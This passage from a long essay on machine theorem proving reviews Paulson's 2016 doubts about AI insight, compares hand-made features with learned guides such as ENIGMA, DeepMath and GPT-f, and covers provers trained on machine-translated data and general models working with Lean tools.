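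Szegedy also removed a remark that learning to program from text would need a lot of curated data. He may have cut some of these passages to save space, but that cannot explain why "surpass" became "rival" or "enables" became "could enable". The new wording also makes the main forecast harder to judge, because "the coming years" has no end date. Only the forecast about mathematical reasoning still has a deadline, which moves to July 2030 if the decade is counted from publication.

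Nine days before the talk, Rute (2020) remarked in the online chat *CICM Machine Learning and Theorem Proving Session* that the talk looked "quite provocative". Szegedy replied that he was just trying to be "a conservative realist" and that over the past year he had adjusted his expectations only upwards. Rute also had high hopes for autoformalization, but found it hard to believe that any program would understand and formalize his own mathematical research within ten years.

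"Human level" is also ambiguous. *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, an essay in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, quotes the 2020 forecast and asks which humans Szegedy meant. Szegedy never defined the term, but in both versions he asked whether a machine could learn to reason as well as the best people in most established areas of mathematics. By that standard, outperforming a typical mathematician in every field would not be enough.

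## Lawrence Paulson's case that insight would stay out of reach

Szegedy wanted a machine that could reason as well as the best mathematicians. In February 2016, more than three years before Szegedy's draft, Paulson told the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list that AI had so far "accomplished nothing that resembles insight or creativity". He had been building proof tools for over 30 years.

In *50 years of proof assistants*, Paulson (2025) recalls coming to Cambridge in 1982 to work on LCF, the system whose kernel design HOL Light and Isabelle later adopted. Its logic had symbols for "for all", "and" and "implies" but none for "or" or "there exists", so he rewrote it. His version still had no negative numbers or decimal notation, and nobody could even state that 2 + 2 = 4 in it. He began Isabelle in 1986, built automatic search into it, and used it to formalize two of Gödel's results,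 the relative consistency of the axiom of choice and the second incompleteness theorem. He knew from daily use where automatic search failed, and he had good reason to speak well of it. He also believed that computers could check serious mathematics. In 1982 he had told a colleague that it would be great to formalize the prime number theorem one day, and in 2005 Jeremy Avigad did so in Isabelle.

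### A dozen lemmas and a chess database

The exchange grew out of a lecture in which Harvey Friedman asked how hard formalization is in practice. Paulson answered that it depends on the subject. He had recently formalized a three-and-a-half-page proof of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem in analysis. It became about ten pages of Isabelle and gave him little trouble, because the original was a precise technical argument. Formalization was frustrating where human intuition is strongest, because obvious remarks about finite sets or limits could take an unreasonable amount of text to spell out.

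Friedman asked why, suggesting that mathematicians might be using powerful principles that nobody had yet stated, or might have an intuition that defies formalization. Paulson thought the explanation was intuition. He believed that insights from experience and general knowledge would "always be light years ahead" of deductive proofs, although only the proofs are always correct. He wrote that he had never tried to replace human intuition, only to assist it.

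Isabelle's automation illustrates the difference. It takes all the obvious steps and adds a little trial and error, but people tell it which theorems count as obvious. Tools called hammers search far more facts, and Paulson thought them good at finding perhaps a dozen lemmas in a gigantic library and combining them correctly. That closes small gaps in an argument, but a mathematician still has to sketch the argument. Search alone soon becomes hopeless for longer proofs, because ten plausible choices at each of 12 steps make a trillion combinations, and 24 steps make a trillion trillion.

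Paulson granted that AI research on mathematics had often been "wildly successful" since the 1950s, but he attributed the successes to calculation. Geometry provers relied on Gröbner bases, an algebraic method for handling systems of polynomial equations, and integration was done by running an algorithm. Chess programs also relied on calculation. They could beat the world champion, but none could explain why a move was good or judge whether an idea that worked in one position would work in another. Calculation was enough for good chess, he argued, because the board has only 64 squares, and "the world of mathematics is quite a bit bigger than that".

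Chess programs also had help that a prover lacks. Paulson pointed out on 17 February that they came with an enormous book of openings and a database of grandmaster games. For millions of likely positions, the program could look up what a grandmaster had played and how the game had ended. He considered this irrelevant to proving new results. His example of what machine learning could do at the time was choosing which of two algorithms to run on a hard problem when running both was impractical, which he called valuable but not intelligence.

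In the same post he added, in brackets, that he couldn't comment about Go, although McAllester had brought up AlphaGo's trained networks 12 days earlier. This left a serious gap in Paulson's argument, which was strong against programs whose rules people had written but didn't address the best existing example of a program that learned its own intuition.

### Easy for a child, hard for a prover

Paulson's best evidence was that what is hard for a theorem prover differs from what is hard for people. He compared Cantor's theorem, the pigeon-hole principle and the mutilated chessboard puzzle.

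Cantor's theorem is that every set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than elements. Suppose that it fails for some set, so that a function f assigns a subset f(x) to each element x and leaves no subset out. Now consider the subset

$$D = \{x : x \notin f(x)\}.$$

Since f is surjective, D = f(d) for some element d. But then d belongs to D exactly when it does not, a contradiction. Although mathematicians regard the theorem as deep, its formal proof is trivial, and Paulson agreed that a program could prove the theorem automatically "because it has a very short proof".

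The pigeon-hole principle is that if n + 1 pigeons occupy n holes, at least two pigeons share a hole. This is obvious, but a formal proof that it holds for every n requires at least an induction.

The chessboard problem is harder still. If two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, the remaining 62 squares cannot be covered by 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. A child can follow this argument, but a prover is given a description of squares and dominoes that need not mention colour, so somebody, or some program, has to think of introducing it. The prover then needs a definition of a tiling, an induction showing that every tiled region has equal numbers of black and white squares, and facts about counting finite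 sets. A SAT-solver can settle the 8 × 8 board by brute force, but Paulson noted that it fails on a bigger board.

Paulson later separated two difficulties in this example. Nobody knew how to automate the insight, and any explicit proof looked "ludicrously baroque" for something so obvious. He said the second difficulty had nothing to do with AI, so only the first counts as evidence for his doubts about AI. He may also have overstated the second. His own earlier paper, *A Simple Formalization and Proof for the Mutilated Chess Board*, gave a concise Isabelle version whose proofs were straightforward apart from some lemmas about the sizes of finite sets. He credited this to well-chosen definitions, which a person had supplied.

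### The well-ordering theorem

Paulson also named two problems he thought were beyond a computer. The harder one came from Friedman, who had asked how long a program would need to prove Zermelo's well-ordering theorem.

A set is well-ordered if its elements are ordered so that every non-empty subset has a first element. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are well-ordered. The integers in their usual order are not, because there is no first negative number, but the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on works. Zermelo's theorem is that every set has such an order, including the real numbers, though nobody has explicitly described one for them.

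The proof orders the set by picking its elements one at a time. The axiom of choice provides a function that picks one element from every non-empty subset. Applying this function to the whole set, and then repeatedly to what remains, gives the elements in the required order. For an infinite set, however, the picking must go on after infinitely many picks, and then after infinitely many more. The proof has to define what it means to continue in this way and show that the process uses up the whole set. A program that starts from bare axioms has to develop most of the machinery for this before it can carry out the proof.

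Paulson answered that he didn't think Zermelo's theorem "could be proved automatically in any amount of time". This is literally false, because a program that lists every possible proof from the axioms of set theory will eventually reach a proof of the theorem. He presumably meant any realistic amount of time. Friedman had asked him about the methods known in 2016, used without human help or a significant library. Friedman had also asked separately about deep learning in the year 2100 or 10,000, which Paulson did not address. Urban bet that a program would prove the theorem within 20 years, but his program would have an easier task because it would have all the earlier Mizar facts and proofs.

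### A hundred composite numbers in a row

The other problem, from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, was whether there are 100 consecutive composite numbers (whole numbers above 1 that are not prime). The prime number theorem implies that there are. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, so the average distance between primes exceeds 101 somewhere beyond e¹⁰¹, which has 44 digits. Paulson asked for a constructive proof, one that gives the numbers, and didn't think that a computer had "a hope with this type of problem".

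Two members of the list gave the construction the same day. Alasdair Urquhart stated it for any n, and Timothy Chow wrote it out for 100:

$$101!+2,\quad 101!+3,\quad \ldots,\quad 101!+101.$$

Here 101! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 101. It is divisible by every k from 2 to 101, so 101! + k is divisible by k too. Chow did not see why this was supposed to be hard for AI. Mario Carneiro replied that a computer would first have to recognize 101! as the key number, and that brute force would take a long time to find it, if it ever did.

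But a program that tests one number after another finds almost at once that the numbers from 370,262 to 370,372 are all composite. The insight matters only for the general claim that such runs can be as long as one likes, which testing can't prove.

Paulson then explained that he had instead meant a mathematician's ability to answer at once that "prime numbers don't behave like that", without a concrete solution. He gave another of Gowers's examples, the sequence 41, 43, 47, 53, 61, in which the difference between terms grows by 2 each time. Intuition again suggests that not all its members are prime. To prove it, one notices that the sequence is n² + n + 41 and tries n = 41, which gives 41 × 43. Paulson knew of no software that could begin to handle a problem needing "a bit of intuition" and some knowledge of the field. This explanation changes the test from constructing the 100 numbers,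 which requires an idea, to doubting that a pattern will continue, which requires only a sense of what is plausible. A program could have either ability without the other.

Walt Read, who had worked in AI, also supported Paulson. He said a programmer could tell a system to think of factorials whenever a question mentions composite numbers, but every such rule adds another branch to an exponentially growing search. He warned that formalizing our best thinking is much harder than it looks before one tries. McAllester answered that programmers no longer had to write the rules. He asked whether a network could propose 101!, and whether another could estimate that "prime numbers don't behave like that". Read objected that neural networks don't really "come up" with anything. McAllester replied that programs that wrote captions for pictures showed a network could already propose expressions over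 a large vocabulary, though neither man had a network that could do this for mathematics.

Gowers did not share Paulson's conclusion. In an earlier comment, which Chow quoted, he said it was possible in principle, though technically difficult, for a computer to invent radically new techniques. Chow guessed that within 50 years computers would solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, better than most contestants. He expected people to respond by deciding that such problems didn't need much insight after all, and thought the same might happen with research. If Chow was right, no result could refute a claim about "insight" unless the person making the claim had named a test beforehand, as Paulson had done with two tests.

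### Friedman's conjectured impossibility result

Friedman wanted to turn such doubts into mathematics. He proposed taking a learning algorithm of the kind used in chess and Go and giving it the axioms of set theory, the statement of the well-ordering theorem and sample proofs of other theorems. Under the heading "THEOREM?", he conjectured that with then-current computer technology, the algorithm would not find a proof of the well-ordering theorem in less than exp(1M) years. If 1M means a million, that number has more than 434,000 digits.

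To prove this, someone would first have to define the class of algorithms. Friedman saw that the definition had to exclude biological evolution, because evolution had produced humans, who found the proof. Urban also objected to the phrase "current computer technology", asking whether a 1,000-line program he wrote to combine existing AI toolkits would count as current or new. His group already used evolutionary algorithms to improve provers, and they were easy to program.

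The theorem's difficulty also needed a measure, and Friedman suggested one the next day. Let n be the length of a program and m the number of steps it runs before it stops and outputs a proof of the theorem T. Then

$$\mathrm{hard}(T) = \min\,(n+m),$$

where the minimum is over all programs that output any proof of T from the axioms. Counting the steps prevents a short program from winning by searching for aeons. But a program may simply contain a finished proof and print it. If printing one character takes one step, hard(T) is therefore at most about twice the length of the shortest proof, and it cannot be less than that length. The measure captures how long a proof has to be, which is a different matter from how hard it is to discover.

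Friedman admitted that a direct attack was not very promising and asked for attainable "toy results" of the same kind. The mutilated chessboard provides one. Heule, Kiesl and Biere describe mutilated chessboard problems as hard for resolution, the style of reasoning behind current SAT-solvers, so the solvers' running time on them grows exponentially. Programs also struggle to discover the abstraction behind the colouring argument. Heule, Kiesl and Biere instead used a stronger proof system and a different short argument that is much easier to compute, so the machine did not need the child's insight. A limit on one method is therefore weak evidence of what machines can do with another.

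Urban expected learning to blur the line between brute force and insight. He added that Paulson was not a "total pessimist" but had been in the field much longer.

### Paulson on AI since 2020

Paulson's history of proof assistants, published on his blog in December 2025, does not mention AI, even in its outlook for the next decade. He expected formal verification to become ordinary for important software. He also expected most mathematicians to go on working as they always had, while proof assistants encroached more and more on their everyday practice. Four months later, in *Why not just use Lean?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that Lean's user community had "lately accomplished astounding things", but complained of hype and of people forgetting nearly 60 years of earlier work.

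He went into AI at length in a set of workshop slides. Paulson, in *AI and Isabelle*, opens with the phrase "Autoformalisation is solved", in quotation marks, above a summary of Urban's recent work on a topology textbook, which Chow (2026), in *Autoformalization using Megalodon*, had brought to the attention of Lean users that January. Paulson then reports his own experiments with Claude, Anthropic's language model, working inside Isabelle:

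| Task | What happened |
|---|---|
| Urysohn's metrization theorem, in topology | Succeeded when he simply pasted in the source text a few lines at a time |
| Among any 18 people, three all know each other or six are all strangers, and 17 people are not enough | "Much harder"; he did not try the part about 17, which required reading a diagram |
| Feuerbach's theorem on the circles of a triangle, from HOL Light | Largely automatic, with hints; 214 lines became nearly 1,500, which he cut to 900 |
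| The optional stopping theorem on fair games, from Lean | Fully automatic, within hours |
| The circle encloses the largest area for a given perimeter | A joint effort, in which he gave hints, stopped wrong turns and did parts by hand |

Most of these tasks started from a proof that people already had, so they hardly test whether a machine can supply an insight, but they go well beyond closing small gaps with a dozen lemmas. The slides also list proving theorems from general knowledge, planning a proof in discussion with the user, and noticing that a claim might be false as stated. The last of these is close to the sense of plausibility that he had not found in any software in 2016.

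Paulson also still worried about whether formal statements were correct, which in 2016 he had called his "main worry when formalising anything". He now wrote that he had no idea whether the automatic translation from Lean was correct. He found Claude's proofs "correct but messy", with needlessly small steps and much duplication, and wanted people to inspect them and make them readable, using Sledgehammer to simplify them. In the slides he did not return to the well-ordering theorem or the composite numbers. He now thought it foolish to make detailed predictions while things were changing so fast.

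## Whether provers need hand-made features and human-made formal data

Paulson's doubts were about what any program could do. Urban and Szegedy both thought that programs could learn to prove theorems, but they differed on what the programs should learn from. Urban's systems mostly learned from features that people had designed, computed over libraries that people had formalized. Szegedy wanted to avoid such features and thought the libraries were much too small. By 2025 the leading open provers for Lean used no hand-made features and trained mostly on statements that a machine had translated. Their success seems to support Szegedy's view, though it depended on amounts of text and computing power that nobody was using for theorem proving when Urban's group designed its features.

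### One formula as a list of numbers

The fact that did the work in the inverse lemma was inv(inv x) = x. A simple learner needs a list of numbers, so somebody has to decide what the numbers record. Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues (2023), in *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50*, describe the recipe in ENIGMA, the version of the E prover to which Urban's group added learned guidance. The program treats the formula as a tree with the equality sign at the top. On the left, one inv hangs below the equality sign, another inv below that, and x at the bottom. On the right there is only x. The program replaces every variable by the same placeholder, written ∗ here, and records items such as these:

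| Kind of feature | What inv(inv x) = x contributes |
|---|---|
| Downward paths of three symbols | "=, inv, inv" and "inv, inv, ∗" |
| Each symbol with the top symbols of its arguments | =(inv, ∗), inv(inv) and inv(∗) |
| Counts | one equation, five symbols |

Each item has a position in the list, where the program stores its value. A large library produces far too many different items, so ENIGMA shortens the list by hashing. It turns each item's name into a large number h and uses the remainder when h is divided by m as the position, where m is the chosen length of the list. ENIGMA also includes features of the goal in the list, because a formula that helps with one goal may be useless for another.

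People made every choice in this recipe, and most of the choices discard information. Because the paths don't distinguish between variables, inv(inv x) = x has the same paths as inv(inv x) = y, an equation that would make all numbers equal, although one of the counts may still separate them. ENIGMA can also drop the names of functions and keep only how many arguments each one takes. Then inv(inv x) = x gets the same list as −(−x) = x. The program can't distinguish these two facts, but whatever it has learned about inverses carries over to negation and to functions defined after its training.

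### The price of a slow guide

With the formula in this form, the learner can be very simple. The k-nearest-neighbour method, or k-NN, finds the k earlier facts whose features most resemble those of the goal and recommends what their proofs used. Rare features count for more. In the usual weighting, a feature that occurs in n out of N formulas has weight

$$\ln\frac{N}{n},$$

so among 50,000 formulas, a symbol that appears in half of them has a weight of 0.7 and one that appears in ten has a weight of 8.5.

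Such a learner trains in seconds and answers almost at once. A neural network may guess better, but inside a prover its slowness is expensive. Suppose that one inference takes time c, one call to the guide takes time g, and guidance divides the number of inferences by r. Guiding every step saves time only if

$$r > 1 + \frac{g}{c}.$$

Urban's prototype MaLeCoP, with r at about 20 and g/c at about 1,000, fell far short of that. By this arithmetic, a crude but very fast guide can prove more theorems per second than a slower, more sophisticated one, and crude guides had the advantage for most of the 2010s. The 2013 run on the whole Mizar library used nothing slower than naive Bayes, k-NN and combinations of them.

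Neural guidance slowed ENIGMA's search, as one of its proofs shows. In April 2020, guided by a neural network running on an ordinary processor, ENIGMA proved that there is a prime above every natural number. The search generated only 2,856 non-trivial formulas in six seconds, but these were enough because the prover found n! + 1, a close relative of the 101! that McAllester had wondered whether a network could propose. It had 328 facts from the library to build on, so it did not invent the idea from nothing. Later versions put quick filters in front of the network and ran it on graphics processors (GPUs), and one of their searches generated over 100,000 formulas in a minute.

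Deepire, a learned guide for the Vampire prover, saves time in a different way: its network judges each formula only by how the prover derived it, without reading the formula itself. In one 504-second search, the network accounted for 18 seconds.

### DeepMath's narrow win

Premise selection was an easier place to try a neural network, since the network ranks premises only once per goal. In *DeepMath*, Alemi, Chollet and colleagues (2016) fed formulas from the Mizar library to neural networks one character at a time, without parsing them or listing their features. The design let them compute each formula's vector once and store it. Comparing every goal with every possible premise would otherwise have taken too much computation.

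A network that reads characters learns little about rare symbols, and 60.3% of the distinct words in the Mizar data occur fewer than ten times. Alemi and colleagues therefore trained a second network that read whole words. For each defined symbol, they gave this network the vector that the first had computed for the symbol's definition, so it had some information about the meaning of even rare symbols.

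They compared these networks with k-NN on hand-made features. Each method ranked the premises for 2,742 test theorems, and the E prover tried the top 16, then the top 32, and so on up to 1,024:

| Ranking method | Proved with the top 16 premises | Proved with up to 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN on hand-made features | 24.6% | 65.1% |
| Network reading characters | 25.1% | 64.3% |
| Network using definitions | 26.8% | 66.4% |
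| The two networks averaged | 30.5% | 67.9% |

(The percentages are higher than the 40% for the whole library because the test included only theorems that some prover had already proved.)

The best single network proved only 36 more theorems than k-NN, a small gain for a method that trained on up to 20 GPUs. The gain also depended on a separate process that searched during training for useless premises the network had ranked highly and fed them back as examples of mistakes. Without this process, the best network proved only 61.3% of the theorems, fewer than k-NN. The networks were more useful in combination with k-NN. The best network and k-NN together proved 74.25%, against 69.8% for the two networks together, so k-NN and the networks were finding different proofs.

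DeepMath also still depended indirectly on hand-made features. All its training examples came from proofs that earlier systems had found, and some of those systems had chosen their premises by k-NN on hand-made features. DeepMath showed that a network could replace the features in the ranker, but not that anyone could have reached that point without them.

### Trees and graphs on the same theorems

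Seven years later, Jakubův and colleagues reported a closer comparison, this time of guides inside the proof search. They took their examples from finished searches. A formula the prover had processed was a good example if it ended up in the proof and a bad one if it did not.

One guide used decision trees on the hand-made features. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers in the list, ending in a score. The program adds up the scores of many trees, each built to correct the ones before it. The other guide was a graph network. Its input is a network of linked nodes that represent clauses (the simple formulas the prover works on), their parts and symbols, and it passes information along the links. It receives information about how a symbol is used but not its name. *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning* (2019) had already tested such a network on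 the DeepMath data, including on guessing a symbol's name from structure alone.

Each prover had 420 seconds per theorem, split among different strategies and lists of premises, on 2,896 Mizar theorems that none of the guides had trained on:

| Prover | Theorems proved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| E, default settings | 1,430 | 49.38% |
| Vampire, competition settings | 1,536 | 53.03% |
| E with strategies found by automatic search | 1,582 | 54.62% |
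| ENIGMA with decision trees on features | 1,610 | 55.59% |
| ENIGMA with graph networks | 1,670 | 57.66% |

All five rows are somewhat flattering, because Jakubův and colleagues picked the best combination of strategies after seeing the results. The graph networks also had the advantage of training on proofs from five rounds of learning with the trees. They ran on a GPU server that kept them loaded, while the trees ran on one processor and spent several seconds of each run loading. Jakubův and colleagues say this favoured the networks. A lead of two percentage points under those conditions is weak evidence that features were limiting the prover.

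The graph network was much better than k-NN at choosing premises. The same version of ENIGMA found 1,089 proofs with the network's choices and 870 with k-NN's. But the network was too slow to rank a whole library, so k-NN first cut the candidates to 512. The best rankings came from combining the graph network with naive Bayes, k-NN and decision trees. A person had also designed the graph, including its three kinds of node and its rule about ignoring names, so some of the manual work had moved from the features into the network.

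### GPT-f

In September 2020, two months after Szegedy's paper, *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) described a prover that used almost none of this. The prover, GPT-f, is a language model that writes proof steps as text. It works in Metamath, a proof assistant whose only rule is substitution. To prove a goal, one names an earlier theorem and specifies what to substitute for its variables.

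One way to prove 3 + 2 = 5 is to use the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. Matching the theorem to the goal fixes A as 3 + 2 and C as 5, but B could be anything. The proof in the library uses 4 + 1, which leaves two smaller goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second holds by the definition of 5. A ranker can suggest the theorem, but the term 4 + 1 must come from elsewhere, and Polu and Sutskever thought that producing such terms might be what provers mainly lacked. GPT-f generates the theorem and the substitution together as one string.

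The search works as follows:

1. The model reads a goal and writes 32 possible steps.
2. A checker throws out the invalid ones. Each remaining step produces new goals, or none if it finishes that branch.
3. The program goes on to the goal that it reached by the most probable steps, measured by the sum of the logarithms of their probabilities.
4. It stops when it has a complete proof, in which no goal is left open on any branch, or after working on 128 goals.

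Training had three stages. The model first learned to predict ordinary text from the web. It then read a mixture of program code, mathematics papers and questions from a mathematics forum. Only after that did it see Metamath, whose library had about 38,000 proofs. Finally the model tried to prove the training theorems again, and Polu and Sutskever retrained it on the proofs it found. They also trained it to estimate the chance that a goal is provable. When a step leaves several goals, all of them have to be proved, so the program multiplies the chances:

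$$V(g) = \prod_{g'} P(g' \text{ is provable}),$$

where g′ runs over all the goals that the step left, including g itself. This value then replaced the sum in step 3.

Because they tested several versions of the same model, the contribution of each kind of training is visible. These are the results for the version with about 700 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, on some 1,000 theorems with four attempts at each:

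| What the model learned from | Proved |
|---|---|
| Metamath proofs only | 31.58% |
| Web text, then Metamath | 39.61% |
| Web text and program code, then Metamath | 41.55% |
| Web text, code and mathematics, then Metamath | 42.56% |
| The same, plus two rounds on its own searches | 47.21% |

With 32 attempts and longer searches, the last version proved 56.22% of a separate test set. The best earlier system for Metamath had proved 21.16%.

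That headline comparison is weak evidence about features, because GPT-f was far larger in every respect than the earlier system, whose three small networks had 300,000 parameters between them. The table provides better evidence. Its first and fourth rows have the same model and the same formal proofs, and the 11-point difference between them comes from text that contains no hand-made features and is mostly unrelated to formal proof. Swapping some of the code for mathematics added only one point, so much of what carried over may have been general familiarity with notation. Polu and Sutskever concede that most of what carried over is probably shallow. Their test theorems were also a random sample, so the model had trained on proofs that came after the theorems it was tested on, which the Mizar experiments of 2012 and 2013 had not allowed.

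Even here, people supplied some knowledge by hand. Metamath has no built-in arithmetic, so Polu and Sutskever wrote generators that produced 400 artificial proofs about sums, quotients and simple algebra, and they chose the weights for the algebra by judging which results looked good. The artificial proofs made up about 1% of the training data. Adding them raised the overall score from 40.28% to 42.56% and the success rate on nine-digit additions from 12% to 76%. Performance fell when their share was increased to 5%.

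### Unnecessary at what scale?

GPT-f needed a lot of computation. One test of the 700-million-parameter model took about 1,000 GPU-hours, or roughly one GPU-hour per theorem, and a single round of retraining took about 20,000. The 2013 Mizar run used at most seven minutes of ordinary processor time per theorem.

Whether provers needed hand-made features therefore depended on the period and on the data and computing power available. In 2016, learned representations barely beat hand-made ones when trained on a few tens of thousands of proofs without pretraining. k-NN was hard to beat on an ordinary processor with a user waiting for an answer, and the strongest Mizar system of 2021 still ran it first. Provers no longer needed the features once they had hundreds of billions of words to learn from and an hour of GPU time for each theorem. None of these experiments tested whether a feature-based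 prover would have done as well with the same hardware.

A k-NN ranker with hand-made features can learn only from material that someone has already formalized, because it computes those features, such as paths and counts, from formulas. A learner that reads text can also use everything else, including web pages. The restriction to formalized material mattered little when formal libraries were the only training data, but it became decisive once pretraining worked. On this point, Szegedy's preference for generic designs was right for the reason he gave, that they have more room to improve.

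### Formal data that nobody wrote

Pretraining did not remove the need for formal proofs, and there were still few of them. In the 2019 draft, Szegedy had also noted that a system for translating mathematics into formal language seemed to need "a significant amount of parallel corpus" before it could start, and that making one would be costly. One workaround he listed was to have a program turn existing formal statements into readable text, then train the translator on the resulting pairs.

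Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, did almost exactly that, but with GPT-4 as the program. GPT-4 had described the statements of Mathlib, Lean's main library, in English. Training on these pairs taught a model to translate English into Lean. The model already knew a lot of mathematics but had struggled to formalize it. It then translated problems from school and undergraduate competitions, 869,659 of which Xin and colleagues had collected from the web.

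Many translations were bad. In one, an assumption said that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, which makes anything provable, as did the faulty axioms that MaLARea exploited in 2007. Xin and colleagues caught such cases by asking the model to prove a contradiction from the assumptions alone, and threw out any statement for which it succeeded. They also had the model grade the statements and dropped the poor ones. That left 712,073 statements, of which at least a fifth were still wrong. So the prover worked on each statement and its negation at the same time and stopped when it had proved either. A proof of the negation is equally useful for training, so even a mistranslation could produce correct training data.

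Several rounds of translating, proving and retraining produced 8 million formal statements with proofs. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the resulting model solved 46.3% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of school and olympiad problems in formal language. GPT-4 solved 23.0%.

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover*, repeated the approach in the open. The largest public collection of competition-style statements in Lean then had 140,000 entries, only 15,700 of them with proofs. Lin and colleagues trained two translators, one on pairs from that collection and one on 170,000 pairs written by Claude, and used them to produce 1.64 million new statements. They then ran eight rounds in which the prover attempted every statement 16 times, Lean checked the attempts, and the successes became training data for the next prover. It eventually proved more than 800,000 of the new statements.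 On miniF2F the final model solved 57.6% of the problems with 32 attempts, 7.6 percentage points more than the previous best model of its kind. It solved only 7 of 644 harder problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

Nobody had to write the proofs, but each round took about 430 GPU-hours and 80,000 hours of CPU time, nearly all of it to attempt and check proofs.

| System | Written by people | Made by machines | Text for pretraining |
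|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath, 2016 | Mizar library | Proofs of 32,524 theorems | None |
| GPT-f, 2020 | About 38,000 Metamath proofs | 400 artificial proofs, plus those found in its own searches | About 276 billion tokens |
| ENIGMA, 2020–2021 | Mizar library | Over 3 million proofs | None |
| DeepSeek-Prover, 2024 | Mathlib statements; 869,659 problems in ordinary language | 8 million statements with proofs | 120 billion tokens of mathematics |
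| Goedel-Prover, 2025 | Most of 928,000 problems in ordinary language | 1.64 million statements, over 800,000 with proofs | Inherited from a DeepSeek model |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

The results in the third column support Urban's expectation more than Szegedy's. Kaliszyk and Urban said in 2013 that better theorem-proving methods produce more data, and ENIGMA reached three million proofs this way, without pretraining or translation. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also learned from its own proofs of machine-translated problems. Later open provers have extended the method. *LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving Hinges on Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes how to generate intermediate steps in bulk without known solutions. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) adds artificial problems to the translated ones and trains the prover to correct its proofs using Lean's error messages.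 In *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), the model learns by trial and error inside Lean. *OProver* (2026) describes a collection of 1.77 million statements with 6.86 million checked proofs, along with failed attempts and their repairs.

Finished proofs, then, are no longer scarce, but statements still are. A prover can learn only from problems that someone has posed, and most of these began as exercises that people wrote for other people. Szegedy was right that informal mathematics would be the main source of statements. DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover both needed a parallel corpus to start, but a general language model could write most of it. The model could do this only because it had already learned formal language from its training text. Szegedy listed the right workaround but overestimated the effort it would take.

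### Programming from text

In the 2019 draft, Szegedy made a stronger claim about ordinary programming, writing of the "seeming impossibility of bootstrapping programming from natural language alone". A system given only a description of what a program should do gets no signal when the program it writes is wrong. He concluded that such a system would have to start with many correct programs curated by people.

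Language models did learn to program, with a lot of code in their training data. GPT-f's training mixture alone included 23 gigabytes of code from GitHub. But the models hardly needed curated data, because public code comes with comments, documentation and forum discussions, which amount to a huge, messy parallel corpus that nobody assembled for the purpose. His literal statement about natural language *alone* therefore still holds, but it was wrong as a forecast of how hard the problem would be. The missing signal was also easier to supply than he thought, because programmers routinely write tests and Lean's checker rejects a bad proof at once.

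A Lean proof is code, so a general model that can write Python may also be able to write Lean without being trained specifically as a prover. *Ax-Prover* (2025) tested this by giving general language models access to Lean tools, with no extra training. These models were competitive on the Putnam problems and beat the best specialized provers on the other test sets. Their lead was largest on the test sets that the Ax-Prover team had made.

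*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports results for proofs that programs meet their specifications. With Lean tools, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, proved 31 of 32 correct tasks in one collection and 136 of 183 in another. A system built around Claude Code, with better search and a module for informal proofs, proved all 32 in the first and 159 of the 183 in the second. In these experiments, such agents did substantially better than the specialized provers, including Kimina-Prover, a 72-billion-parameter model that worked only in Lean.

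These results are strong evidence that a prover doesn't need its own formal training set. They are weaker evidence that formal data doesn't matter, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's training data, which may well include a lot of Lean.

There is also evidence on the other side. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) describes general models as weak in Lean and specialized models as weak at using tools. The first description may hold for smaller general models but hardly fits Claude. Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialized model, scored close to zero on a test of calling outside functions, although the general model it was built from had scored 89.4%. Training on 100 examples of tool use in Lean restored most of this skill. It also raised the prover's score on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems, from 21.51% to 25.81%.

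*MathAdv* (2026) points to the same narrowness. Hints in ordinary language about which idea to use helped two general DeepSeek models write Lean proofs. The hints substantially reduced the success of two versions of the original Goedel-Prover, because those models had learned to go straight from a formal statement to a formal proof.

### New terminology

A prover trained on one library may fail when someone defines new concepts. Jakubův and colleagues tested this on a later version of the Mizar library, which had 242 new articles that ENIGMA had not been trained on. With premises from the human proofs and 120 seconds per theorem, ENIGMA proved 52.7% of the theorems in the whole new library, while E without learned guidance proved 34.32%.

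Most of that library was old, though, and the graph network had trained on much of it. The 13,370 new theorems are a better test, and more than half of them use new terms. ENIGMA proved 5,934 of them and E proved 3,751, or about 44% and 28%. The rates for the old library were 59.65% and 38.22%, so the new theorems were harder. But ENIGMA still proved 58% more theorems than E, compared with 56% more on the old library. The network had never relied on names, so what it had learned about the shape of proofs carried over almost completely.

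Jakubův and colleagues called this unusual in a field dominated by large language models "that typically struggle on new terminology", but they did not test a language model. Later evidence supports their claim for specialized provers. *LAMP* (2026) cites work in which these provers became less effective in unfamiliar areas, and mentions two benchmarks, TaoBench and miniCTX, built to measure how provers perform outside Mathlib or in new projects. The Ax-Prover results also fit this, since the specialized provers trailed furthest on new test sets.

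The remark looks out of date for general models with tools. Such a model can look up and read an unfamiliar definition, much as DeepMath's second network got the meaning of a rare symbol from its definition. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, searching the library let a prover use theorems that it could not have written from memory. The program-verification results are also encouraging, because each task comes with its own definitions. But none of these experiments measured how much worse a model does when only the vocabulary changes. Giving a language model the 13,370 Mizar theorems, once with their real names and once with meaningless ones, would measure this directly.

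## Whether olympiad problems need symbolic machinery

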